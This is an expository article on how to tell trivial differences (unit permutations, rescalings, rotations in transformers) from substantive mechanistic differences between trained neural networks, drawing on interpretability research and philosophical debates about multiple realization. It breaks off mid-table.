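# Trivial and substantive differences between trained neural networks that do the same task

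## Weights, functions and mechanisms: three ways for two networks to be the same

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the search for weights that make the function do some task, such as naming the object in a photograph. Two networks trained separately on the same task almost never end up with the same weights. Part of the difference is trivial, because the same pieces can appear in a different order or at a different scale. Part of it may be a real difference in how the two networks arrive at their answers. Distinguishing trivial differences from real ones matters to anyone who studies training, and to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute inside.

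### Networks and training

The basic components, as *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) lists them, are neurons, activations, biases, weights and layers. A layer is a row of neurons, or units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds one more number (its bias) and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. The result is the unit's activation. Layers between the input and the output are hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. A very common choice for the non-linear function is ReLU, the rectified linear unit: ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so negative totals become zero and positive ones pass through unchanged. With one input number and one hidden layer of N units, the whole network is

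f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + … + a_N·ReLU(w_N x + b_N),

where the w's are incoming weights, the b's biases and the a's outgoing weights. Deeper networks, in the definition that Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use, feed each layer's output into the next. "The weights" of a network usually means all of these numbers together, biases included.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes training as finding weights for which the network approximates a desired but unknown function. The loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on the training examples. The weights start random, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm, repeatedly changes all of them slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on a small batch of examples. A single number, the seed, fixes the initial weights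 and the order of the data.

The random seed has little effect on accuracy. Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained one small image classifier from 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. The worst run classified 89.01% of the test pictures correctly and the best 90.83%. Picard found this worrying, because computer-vision researchers treat a gap of that size as publishable progress, and concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, tested that idea with 60,000 runs of a training procedure that averages 94.42% accuracy, checking whether runs that did well on one half of the test pictures also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02%. In short trainings, runs that did well on one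 half did tend to do well on the other, but when training runs to completion, most of the spread seems to be noise from a finite test set.

Networks trained from different starting points can have similar accuracy but very different weights. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, wrote each trained network's weights as one long vector and measured the cosine of the angle between vectors from different starting points, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The vectors were essentially perpendicular, while the accuracies were similar. Runs can also diverge without a new seed. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) is about this sensitivity to starting conditions. Jordan, repeating an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, found that flipping one bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement between two runs' predictions as a fresh start does, though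 the effect depended on how long training lasted.

### Same weights, same function, same mechanism

Two networks can be the same in three senses. They have the same weights if each weight in one equals the weight in the same position in the other. They compute the same function if they give the same output for every possible input. They share a mechanism if they produce their outputs through corresponding parts that do the same jobs and affect one another in the same way.

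Mechanism is the hardest of the three to define. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes mechanistic interpretability as aiming to model a network's internal causal structure, so that a behaviour can be explained as a series of computational steps on the input. In practice, researchers often look for a circuit, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats as a graph of components and their causal interactions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) divide such an explanation into the algorithm (the "what") and the place in the network that carries it out (the "where"). An algorithm in this sense specifies a sequence of steps but not how units and weights implement them.

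If two networks with the same architecture have the same weights, they also have the same function and the same mechanism. But networks with the same function or the same mechanism can have different weights, sometimes very different ones.

Two networks can be equally accurate and still compute different functions. In Jordan's longest trainings, 36.2% of the networks got one test picture right and 60.7% got another right, although their overall scores barely differed. In 21.8% of the runs the network got both right, about what independent errors would produce. Two runs with the same score will therefore usually fail on somewhat different pictures. Agreement on a whole test set can also mislead, because easy inputs may account for it. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, reports that inputs unlike the training data tend to bring out larger differences.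 Networks can learn different functions even on a task as small as XOR, where the answer is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1 and there are only four cases to get right. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026), Theiss, Saxe and colleagues trained ReLU networks with two hidden units on XOR and obtained six distinct solutions, which fall into two families that solve the task with different functions.

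Two networks can compute exactly the same function and still have different weights. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a control experiment that shuffled the units within each hidden layer of trained networks, moving every connection along with its unit. On 4,096 random inputs, the outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is the size of a rounding error. *Swap and Scale*, a short post on ReLU networks, notes that a layer of N units has N! possible orders. For ten units, that is 3,628,800.

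Two networks can also produce the same outputs through different mechanisms. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) give an example using a picture of a skull. It was generated by a network from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by picking the ones they liked. The network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns that pixel's colour, so one image shows its output at every pixel. They rewrote the network as an ordinary layered one without changing its computation, then used SGD to train a second network of the same layered design, starting from random weights, to reproduce the picture. The two networks' skulls are effectively identical.

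The two networks are organized very differently inside. In the bred one, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained copy, the two halves do not become symmetric until the output layer. Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and watched the image. Some weights in the bred network opened the mouth or made the skull wink, whereas every weight they tried in the trained copy only distorted the picture. They then checked mixtures of units, in case these had a tidy structure that individual units did not show, and moved the weights in random directions. The contrast remained. This proves that one function can have two mechanisms, but the two networks were produced in quite different ways, in a toy setting, so it does not show how often two seeds of an ordinary training run differ this much.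 The difference may matter in practice, since a follow-up, *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), links the tidier organization to keeping old skills while learning new ones.

In a second case, Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, studied networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One simple algorithm for this is to sort the list and compare it with 1, 2, …, 10, and another is to count and look for duplicates. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six transformers (the type of network behind today's language models), four that sort and two that count, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 variants score at least 96%. Because the researchers designed the networks to carry out these algorithms, the result is again evidence about what is possible, not about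 what training tends to produce.

Differences in hidden activity alone are weaker evidence of a difference in mechanism than they seem. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analysed linear networks, where the hidden layer only recodes the input and the outgoing weights can undo almost any recoding. They could therefore choose weights that arranged the hidden activity in the shape of an elephant while keeping the outputs on the training data correct. Theiss and colleagues get a similar effect in ReLU networks with spare units, where two networks can compute exactly the same function and yet have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity in the hidden layer. Even a spare unit with an outgoing weight of zero can reshape those patterns without affecting the output.

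Méloux and colleagues trained a tiny network on XOR and found that more than one algorithm perfectly passed the field's standard causal tests as an explanation of the same weights. Whether two networks count as having the same mechanism thus depends on the test and the level of description, so researchers need to specify both before they count mechanisms.

### Two hidden units, worked by hand

A network small enough to check on paper makes the bookkeeping plain. Take

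f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both units have incoming weight 1. The first has bias 0 and outgoing weight 1, and the second has bias −1 and outgoing weight −1. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (2019) shows that a ReLU unit with one input is a piecewise linear function with a single kink, at minus the bias divided by the incoming weight. The kinks here are at 0 and 1, and the two units together make a ramp whose output is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At x = 2, the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 1, so f(2) = 2 − 1 = 1.

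If the two units swap places and each keeps its own weights, the sum becomes −1 + 2, which is still 1. This is the permutation symmetry. As Jacobson (2024) puts it in *Visualization of Permutation Symmetry*, "Nothing's changed except where we've stored things."

Suppose we next multiply the incoming weight and bias of the unit with its kink at 1 by 4, and divide its outgoing weight by 4. The unit now computes ReLU(4x − 4), which is 4 at x = 2. Multiplying by the outgoing weight of −1/4 gives −1, as before, so f(2) is still 1. The function is also unchanged at every other x, because ReLU(4z) = 4·ReLU(z). This is the rescaling symmetry. *Swap and Scale* mistakenly allows any non-zero factor, but the factor must be positive, as Grigsby and colleagues require. With a factor of −4, the unit would compute ReLU(−4x + 4), which is 0 at x = 2, and f(2) would be 2.

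Now average the original weights with the swapped ones, position by position.

| Network | First unit (weight in, bias, weight out) | Second unit (weight in, bias, weight out) | f(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 0, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 1 |
| Swapped | 1, −1, −1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Swapped, then rescaled | 4, −4, −1/4 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Average of original and swapped | 1, −1/2, 0 | 1, −1/2, 0 | 0 |

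Both outgoing weights become 0, so averaging the weights of two networks that compute the same function gives a network that outputs 0 for every x. At a fraction t of the distance from the original weights to the swapped weights, f(2) equals (1 − 2t)², which falls gradually from 1 to 0 at the halfway point and then rises back to 1.

Written as vectors of six numbers, the original and the swapped network lie √10, or about 3.2, apart, and the cosine between them is exactly 0. They are as perpendicular as the networks that Fort and colleagues trained from different starting points, and they are one function stored in two orders. Change only the second outgoing weight of the original, from −1 to 0, and the new network lies at distance 1, much closer, yet its output now grows without limit as x grows. The distance between weights is a poor guide to the distance between networks. (Fort and colleagues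 did not rely on it. They note that different weights can give the same function, and they measured disagreement between predictions as well.)

Full-sized networks behave in much the same way. *Parle* (2017), a paper on training several copies of a network in parallel, reports that simply averaging the weights of separately trained networks gave a network with close to 90% validation error. Reordering each network's units to resemble those of the first network before averaging reduced the error to 18.7%.

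### How many solutions?

*Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) compares two small networks that both learned to recognize an ellipse with about 99% accuracy. The lines at which their hidden units switch on differ clearly when one compares the units in order, first with first and second with second. But a network would also differ in this way from a copy of itself with the hidden units shuffled, so the comparison is informative only after one undoes any reordering.

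*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports that, in narrower networks, the researchers found no permutation of neurons that let two trained networks be joined by a straight line in weight space without a rise in loss. The paper suggests that the two solutions are therefore genuinely different. They may be, but a failed search does not prove that no such permutation exists, and two networks whose weights cannot be aligned may still carry out the same algorithm.

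If the output may have a bias of its own, the ramp f can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(−x). At x = 2, both hidden units in this version give zero and the output comes entirely from the constant, whereas both units in the original are active. No swap or positive rescaling of the units turns one version into the other. It is unclear whether this counts as a second way to compute the ramp or as the first way written backwards.

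Philosophers speak of multiple realization when different structures do the same job, and a particular set of trained weights that does the job is a realizer of it. At a stated level of description, a difference between two realizers is trivial if they compute the function in the same way and substantive if they compute it in different ways. Researchers who report many different solutions to one task have counted realizers, but that count doesn't show how many of them differ substantively.

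## What makes a difference between realizers count

Philosophers debated when two realizers really differ long before anyone compared two trained networks. In 1967 Hilary Putnam attacked the view that each type of mental state is identical to a type of brain state, as water is identical to H₂O. He pointed out that mammals, reptiles and molluscs all seem able to feel pain, although their nervous systems differ greatly. If one mental state has many physical realizers, it cannot be identical to any one of them.

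The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that this argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Recent critics have questioned whether mental states have many realizers, arguing that Putnam's followers too readily count physical differences as new realizations. Current definitions reflect this dispute. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines multiple realizability as one cognitive kind having more than one "relevantly different" physical realizer, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which differences are relevant.

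### Corkscrews

Lawrence Shapiro argued in 2000 that a physical difference makes a new realization only if it affects how the thing does its job. In his example, two corkscrews that differ only in colour remove corks in the same way. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one also remove corks in the same way, because "relative to the properties that make them suitable for removing corks, they are identical". A waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew are different realizations because they have different parts that act on one another differently. The waiter's corkscrew has a single lever that braces against the rim of the bottle, while the winged corkscrew has two arms whose toothed ends drive the screw upwards.

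Thomas Polger and Shapiro make the same point about watches in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Two watches are not different kinds of realization just because one has a slightly longer minute hand. They admit that it is hard to say precisely what makes a difference relevant, but they think anyone who appeals to multiple realization has to explain it.

Shapiro also posed a dilemma about two things that seem to do the same job in different ways. If they share the properties that matter to the job, they are not distinct realizations. If they don't, they are two different kinds of thing, and hardly any interesting generalization covers both. For example, all mousetraps can catch mice, but little else of interest is true of mousetraps in general.

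The dilemma is weaker for networks than for mousetraps or brains, because two networks can compute exactly the same function, and every theorem about that function then holds for both. Kenneth Aizawa answered Shapiro in 2013 with cases of this kind. In these cases, which he called compensatory differences, a change in one underlying property cancels a change in another, leaving the property they jointly produce unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU unit is an example.

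### Polger and Shapiro's four conditions

Polger and Shapiro turned the corkscrew idea into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book* (2016). The test uses two ways of classifying things. For present purposes, one of them sorts things by what they do and the other by how they work inside. In the wording that the review of *The Multiple Realization Book* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes, the classifications are S1 and S2, and the conditions on two things A and B come to this:

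1. S1 puts A and B in the same kind.
2. S2 puts them in different kinds.
3. The factors that make S2 separate them are among the factors that make S1 group them together.
4. The relevant variation between them in S2 is distinct from the variation that S1 finds within the kind.

The relevance condition requires that the factors that separate two realizers also be factors that group them together. A difference in colour fails this condition because colour plays no part in what makes something a corkscrew. Polger and Shapiro call cases that meet the condition "differently the same", and they think camera eyes and compound eyes are an example.

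The last condition excludes mere individual differences. Members of a kind vary in how they perform, and a difference in construction that explains only this variation does not amount to a second way of doing the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Shapiro's example of an experiment in which researchers rerouted ferrets' visual nerves to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see, but markedly worse than ordinary ferrets, and in Shapiro's view the difference between the brains explained only that difference in sight.

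This condition comes up all the time with networks trained from different seeds. Jordan's image classifiers had nearly equal accuracy but made mistakes on different pictures. A difference in weights that explains why one of them misclassifies a certain picture and another does not is an individual difference. To be substantive, a difference has to be in how the two networks classify the pictures they both get right.

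Mark Couch and Mazviita Chirimuuta have criticized the test. Couch finds two standards of relevance in the book, which need not agree. One depends on the classifications scientists use, and the other on whether a property helps to explain the function. Chirimuuta objects that corkscrews are toy examples, and that the condition on individual differences would probably exclude many cases in which a living system maintains a function while its parts change. Polger and Shapiro also had a particular purpose, since they explain in The Brains Blog's *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* that they take the "job description" of multiple realization to be incompatibility with brain-based theories of the mind. Someone who compares networks has a different purpose and may reasonably want a looser test. But it is hard to see how any test could drop the relevance condition, since a difference in paint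 would then be enough for a new realization.

### Looser accounts, and the matter of grain

In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, Aizawa and Gillett count almost any difference between realizers. On their account, lower-level properties realize a higher-level property when they together give a thing the powers that define it. If two different sets of properties at the same scientific level both do this, they are two realizations. Their evidence comes from the visual cortex, where neighbouring cells respond to lines at different angles and the arrangement of these cells varies from animal to animal. Even in one adult animal, a small share of the tiny spines that carry connections between neurons appears or disappears over a few months. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that people realize the same psychological states in many ways, and they are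 content to agree with Brian Keeley that this is true in "an almost trivial sense".

They concede that it would be better to connect such variation to the powers of particular neurons, and those powers to a particular psychological ability, but neuroscience cannot yet do this. In a small artificial network, one can easily work out exactly what each weight contributes, so there is less justification for treating a difference in structure alone as a difference in how the network performs the task.

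Maley and Piccinini (2012), in *The Metaphysics of Mind and the Multiple Sources of Multiple Realizability*, distinguish realizations that differ in their components, their organization, or both. The distinction applies easily to neural networks, with units as components and connections as organization. In an online discussion of the paper, Aizawa complained that the definition was even more permissive than his own. Piccinini replied that he and Maley did not mean that every difference counts, though perhaps they had not made this explicit. Polger, in the same discussion, suggested that they needed to require distinct components, which is a stronger requirement than non-identical ones.

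William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued in a 1999 paper that philosophers arrive at multiple realization by describing mental states coarsely and brain states finely. Philosophers count an octopus and a human as both being in pain on the loosest similarity, but they treat any small difference between the two brains as a difference in kind. Bechtel and Mundale hold that mental states and brain states match up across species when both are described at the same level of detail.

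The same mismatch can easily arise with networks. "Classifies small pictures with about 94% accuracy" is a very coarse description of a function, while a list of every weight is the finest possible description of a mechanism. If we use these two descriptions together, every training run yields a new realizer. A finer description of the function, such as the exact output on every picture, would show that most of these networks compute different functions.

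One can coarsen the description of the mechanism only so far in response. McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, regard today's deep networks as the most plausible alternative realizations of human psychological capacities so far. They object that Bechtel and Mundale could make brains and networks match only by defining a "brain area" entirely by its function. Neurons or silicon could then realize the brain area itself, and multiple realization would return one level down. McGrath and Russin compare networks with brains, but their point also applies to comparisons between two networks. A description of the mechanism so coarse that it fits every network that does the task only restates the task.

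### Why permuted networks do not count

With the relevance condition in hand, one can state the case against counting permuted networks separately as an argument.

1. Two realizers of a function differ substantively only if they differ in something that bears on how they perform the function.
2. Permuting the hidden units of a network changes neither what any unit computes nor how any unit affects another. It changes only each unit's position in the list.
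3. A hidden unit's position in the list has no bearing on how the network performs the function.
4. Permuted networks therefore differ only trivially, and they do not multiply realize the function.

The opening premise is Shapiro's. Anyone who denies it has to accept that a single layer of ten units provides millions of realizations of whatever the network computes.

The claim that permutation leaves causes and computations unchanged rests on a pairing of units. Each unit in the original network has a counterpart in the permuted one with the same bias and the same incoming and outgoing weights, connecting it to the counterparts of the same units. Any intervention on a unit, such as silencing it or fixing its activation at 5, has the same effect on the output as the same intervention on its counterpart. The pairing supports the claim because it preserves every causal relation. Merely pairing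 the elements of two systems would not be enough. Endicott, discussing the mathematical notion of realization as a mapping, observes in *Multiple Realizability* that a mapping alone cannot distinguish a genuine realization from a simulated one.

A hidden unit's position in its layer does not matter because the next layer sums the weighted activations it receives, and the order of the terms does not affect a sum. Input and output positions do matter because each has a fixed meaning, so swapping a classifier's "cat" and "dog" outputs changes the function.

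The conclusion does not depend on Shapiro's strict standard. Aizawa and Gillett individuate properties by the powers they contribute, and a position in a list contributes none, so by their definition a permuted network has the same set of realizing properties as the original. By Maley and Piccinini's definition, it has the same components in the same organization. *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?* (Maimon and Hemmo, 2022) cites a close biological parallel from the debate over the brain. Carrie Figdor, who defends multiple realization as a live empirical hypothesis, allows that duplicate brain areas serving one function would not count as multiple realizations, just as a person's two kidneys do not.

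### Damage to unit 17

One might object that permuted networks behave differently under damage. Deleting unit 17 from each will usually cause different errors in their outputs. For example, the two-unit ramp ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) outputs 1 at x = 2. Deleting the first unit changes the output to −1, but if the units are swapped beforehand, deleting the first changes it to 2.

The numbers are right, but one deletion removed the unit with its kink at 0 and the other removed the unit with its kink at 1. If the researcher removes the unit with its kink at 0 from both networks, both give −1. "Unit 17" is only a label, so deleting unit 17 from both networks doesn't test whether they have the same units.

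The objection partly holds when a process outside the network picks out units by number. A faulty memory chip might corrupt the unit stored in slot 17, or a programmer might average two networks position by position. The order of the units then affects how the whole system behaves, where the system includes the chip or the averaging procedure as well as the network. Order is a relevant difference if a researcher wants to explain that behavior, but it is still irrelevant to how either network computes its function.

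### Rescaling, learning and rounding

Rescaling is harder to dismiss as mere relabelling, because it changes the activation. In the original ramp, the unit with its kink at 1 has incoming weight 1, bias −1 and outgoing weight −1. In the rescaled copy, these values are 4, −4 and −1/4, so the unit's activation at x = 2 is 4 instead of 1. If someone sets the activation to 1 in both versions, the unit contributes −1 to the output in the original and −1/4 in the rescaled copy.

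To make the experiments agree, one has to translate the values as well as the names, so that 1 in the original corresponds to 4 in the copy. This seems reasonable, because the copy measures an intermediate quantity in smaller units and converts back at the end. But by Aizawa's standard of compensatory differences, the rescaled network is a new realization. The two sides agree on the facts and disagree only about whether a change of scale, together with its exact correction, makes a second way of doing something.

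A stronger objection is that the scale affects how the network changes with further training. In SGD, the change to an outgoing weight is proportional to the unit's activation. Rescaling has made the activation 4 times larger and the outgoing weight 4 times smaller, so a training step changes that weight by 16 times as much as before, relative to its size. The step changes the incoming weight and the bias by one sixteenth as much, relative to their sizes. After a single step, the two networks will generally no longer compute the same function.

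Many training procedures also add a penalty for large weights, often the sum of their squares. For this unit, counting the bias, that sum is 3 in the original and just over 32 in the copy. Rounding also affects the two differently. If a device stores weights at evenly spaced values, a rounding error of 0.01 in the outgoing weight shifts the output at x = 2 by 0.01 in the original and by 0.04 in the copy, although the copy is less sensitive to errors in the incoming weight.

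Whether these effects of scale matter depends on which function the researcher wants to explain. If the question is how the trained network turns inputs into outputs, gradients and penalties don't matter, because the weights no longer change. Scale is relevant if the question is how the network learns or how well it withstands rounding. But then the two networks differ in the very function being explained, so they fail Polger and Shapiro's requirement that they belong to the same kind.

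Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, considers a similar question about brains, whose connections keep changing while they work. Cao allows that we can perhaps ignore this plasticity when duplicating what a brain does over a few hundred milliseconds. Plasticity plays a larger part in learning and memory, and it may matter even over short periods for adaptation and stability. Operation is easier to separate from learning in artificial networks, because a person can stop the training and leave the weights fixed.

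Scale can be informative even when it is trivial. McGrath and Russin illustrate the general point with chess, which people can play with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand. A pawn's shape isn't what makes it a pawn, but someone inferring the rules by watching could learn a lot from seeing that the pieces in the front row all look alike. Similarly, the scale of a unit's weights may hold clues about the network's training, even though it is irrelevant to how the network computes.

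Permutation passes these tests far more easily than rescaling does. It only changes the order in which the penalty's terms are added, and each weight receives the same gradient as its counterpart. In exact arithmetic, two permuted copies trained further on the same data would remain permuted copies indefinitely. But computers round, and adding numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Flipping a single bit in the starting weights can change where a training run ends up, so the order of the units might affect the outcome of a long run through rounding alone.

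### Two ways to compute an absolute value?

Permutations and rescalings are easy cases compared with the following pair of networks, each with two hidden units:

g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

h(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 10) + 10

The networks g and h both compute |x| for every x ≥ −10. Both of g's kinks are at 0, while h has kinks at 0 and −10. Permuting or rescaling units doesn't move their kinks, so neither operation can turn one network into the other.

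| x | g(x) | h(x) | g without its ReLU(x) unit | h without its ReLU(x) unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 + 0 = 3 | 6 − 13 + 10 = 3 | 0 | −3 |
| −3 | 0 + 3 = 3 | 0 − 7 + 10 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| −15 | 0 + 15 = 15 | 0 − 0 + 10 = 10 | 15 | 10 |

Described as sequences of steps, g and h look like two different algorithms. The network g splits the problem into cases: one unit passes positive numbers through, and the other flips the sign of negative ones. In h, the unit with its kink at −10 is active for all x above −10, where it and the constant 10 together produce −x. So h flips the sign of every number in that range, then adds 2x if x was positive. The deletions in the table support this description. At x = 3, removing the ReLU(x) unit from g leaves an output of 0, while removing it from h leaves −3, because the sign is flipped but 2x is not added.

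The networks g and h look like one algorithm when described by the shape of their output. Both produce a line with slope −1, bend it at 0 and continue with slope 1. In g, two units each contribute half of the bend, and in h a single unit contributes all of it. Supporters of this view can add that ReLU(−x) always equals ReLU(x) − x. Substituting this into the formula for g gives 2·ReLU(x) − x, which is what h computes from −10 upwards. The rewriting takes one line, so perhaps g and h are only two codings of one method.

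That argument is weaker than it looks, because any two formulas for the same function are equal. Sun and Toneva's two ways of checking a list, sorting and counting, also agree on every list, but most people would still call them different algorithms. The identity does show that g and h are closely related, but whether that makes them one algorithm depends on how much a formula can be rewritten before it counts as a different algorithm. Polger and Shapiro's conditions do not settle this either. If S2 classifies networks by their steps, g and h meet all four conditions for x ≥ −10, but if it classifies them by where the output bends, they belong to the same kind in S2 and fail the requirement of being different.

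The answer also depends on the inputs. Between −10 and 0, the ReLU(x) unit outputs zero in both networks, and each network computes −x using its other unit. The only difference is that h adds 10 and takes it away again, which looks like pure coding. For positive inputs, h needs both of its units where g needs one. Below −10 the outputs differ, so over all numbers g and h do not realize the same function, and no weight symmetry can relate them. If inputs never fall below −10, g and h could be related, but only by an effective symmetry.

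In the online discussion of Maley and Piccinini, Dan Weiskopf remarked that whether a property is multiply realized depends on how one specifies it. Aizawa wondered whether a new specification just picks out a new property. Aizawa's suggestion is right for the choice of inputs, because "|x| from −10 upwards" and "|x| for all numbers" are different functions. It does not help with the choice between steps and shape, where the function and inputs stay fixed and changing the description of the mechanism is enough to turn one algorithm into two.

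## Changes of the weights that leave the function unchanged

We can determine algebraically whether a reordering or a rescaling can turn one set of weights into another, but whether g and h run the same algorithm depends on how we describe them. Robert Hecht-Nielsen began the search for weight changes that leave the function unchanged in 1990, and researchers have since extended it to transformers.

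Write θ for a network's full list of weights and f_θ for the function it computes. A weight symmetry is a reversible rule φ that turns any list of weights into another list, such that

f_φ(θ)(x) = f_θ(x) for every θ and every input x.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) points out that these rules form a group, meaning that applying two in succession gives another such rule, and each can be undone.

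Taken literally, this definition is too broad. If θ and θ′ compute the same function, the rule "exchange θ with θ′ and leave every other list of weights alone" satisfies it. A symmetry would then relate any two networks that compute the same function, so the concept would add nothing. In practice, researchers therefore study symmetries that have a formula based on the architecture. Another reason, given by Zhao and colleagues, is that the full group is usually too hard to describe.

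### Permutations, sign flips and rescalings

Take a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where W₁ and W₂ are tables (matrices) of incoming and outgoing weights, b₁ and b₂ are biases, and σ is the non-linear function. Suppose two invertible matrices A and B satisfy σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every z. Then one can replace W₁ by AW₁, b₁ by Ab₁ and W₂ by W₂B⁻¹. The hidden layer's output changes from σ(z) to Bσ(z), and B⁻¹ undoes the change. Finding the symmetries of a layer therefore largely comes down to finding matrices that pass through its non-linearity.

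If σ acts on each unit separately and in the same way, every permutation matrix P passes through, because reordering the units before or after applying σ makes no difference. The inverse of P is its transpose Pᵀ, which gives the permutation symmetry:

W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁, W₂ → W₂Pᵀ.

Tanh, an S-shaped curve that was once a common choice for the activation function σ, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Flipping the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. In matrix form, the change is W₁ → SW₁, b₁ → Sb₁, W₂ → W₂S, where S is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each 1 or −1.

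For ReLU, the matrix is a diagonal matrix D with one positive entry per unit, and the rescaling symmetry is W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁, W₂ → W₂D⁻¹. If there is no non-linearity, any invertible matrix can take the place of D. This freedom let Braun, Grant and Saxe arrange a linear network's hidden activity in the shape of an elephant.

Permutations are discrete, so one can count them. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives about 10^3498 for a network with three layers of 512 units. Each layer has 512! possible orders, about 10^1166.5, and the layers can be reordered independently, so the total is (512!)³, or about 10^3499.6. The published figure is slightly lower, apparently because the exponent was rounded down to 1,166 before being multiplied by three. *Git Re-Basin* also gives 10^35160 for VGG16 and 10^55109 for ResNet50, two standard image classifiers, and estimates that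 the observable universe has 10^82 atoms.

Rescalings are continuous, so we count the independent directions in which they can move the weights, one for each hidden unit. If the network with three layers of 512 units has 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 picture) and ten outputs, it has 932,362 weights, which can move in as many independent directions. Rescaling accounts for 1,536 of these, or under 0.2%. Permutations make an enormous number of copies of each network but do not reduce the number of directions.

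### Attention heads and rotations

A transformer represents each piece of text, or token, as a list of d numbers. Its attention heads pass information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's list by a matrix W_Q to get a query and by W_K to get a key, and it compares queries with keys to decide how much each token should take from each other token. What a token passes on is its list multiplied by W_V and then by W_O. With the tokens' lists as the rows of X, the head computes

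softmax(XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √d_k) · XW_V W_O,

where d_k is the length of a query and softmax turns each row of scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

The four matrices appear only in two products, W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O. Any invertible matrix A can go into the first product and any invertible B into the second:

W_Q → W_QA, W_K → W_K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, W_V → W_VB, W_O → B⁻¹W_O.

In each product, the inserted matrix and its inverse cancel. If queries have 64 numbers, A has 64² = 4,096 entries to choose, which gives far more freedom than a ReLU layer of 64 units has. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged, because the layer adds up their outputs.

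Many current language models have less freedom than this, because they encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through angles that depend on the position. *GaugeQuant* (2026) shows that a rotation of the queries and keys must commute with these position rotations to leave the function unchanged, which allows only separate rotations in d_k/2 planes. With 64 numbers per query, this reduces the number of independent directions of rotation from 2,016 to 32. The freedom between W_V and W_O remains, although heads that share keys and values must also share the rotation. Feed-forward layers, the transformer's version of the hidden layers above, often use a non-linearity called SwiGLU, which multiplies two sets of numbers together. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) shows that one can rescale the set that enters linearly if one rescales the outgoing weights by the inverse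 factor.

Another symmetry runs through the whole transformer. Each layer reads a normalized copy of every token's list and adds its result to the original, and the running total is known as the residual stream. A common way to normalize is RMSNorm, which divides a list x by its root-mean-square size:

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x / ‖x‖.

Multiplying a vector x by an orthogonal matrix R, which is a rotation or a reflection, does not change its length ‖x‖. So RMSNorm(xR) = RMSNorm(x)R, as *ARO* (2026) sets out. One can therefore multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by R on the right, and every matrix that reads from it by Rᵀ on the left, without changing the network's function. R has to be the same in every layer, whereas a permutation of hidden units can differ from layer to layer.

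RMSNorm usually also multiplies each of the d numbers by a learned gain. A general rotation mixes numbers that have different gains, so rotating before RMSNorm no longer gives the same result as rotating after it. Reordering the numbers still does, if the gains are reordered in the same way. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) traces how each part of the network has to change to match such a reordering. If the gains are instead absorbed into the matrices applied next, every rotation is a symmetry again, so a network's symmetries depend partly on how it is parameterized.

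*Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a page of research notes, argues that if a network can be rotated without changing its function, one should hesitate to say that a particular unit represents a particular thing. Unit 37 may respond to a grandmother's face in one network, while an equivalent network has no single unit that does. This caution holds for the individual numbers in the residual stream and in queries and keys, but applies much less to the hidden units of a ReLU layer, because a general rotation does not commute with ReLU.

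### From permutations to invertible maps

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) arranges these symmetries by how much freedom each part of a network allows.

| Class | Matrices allowed | Where it arises |
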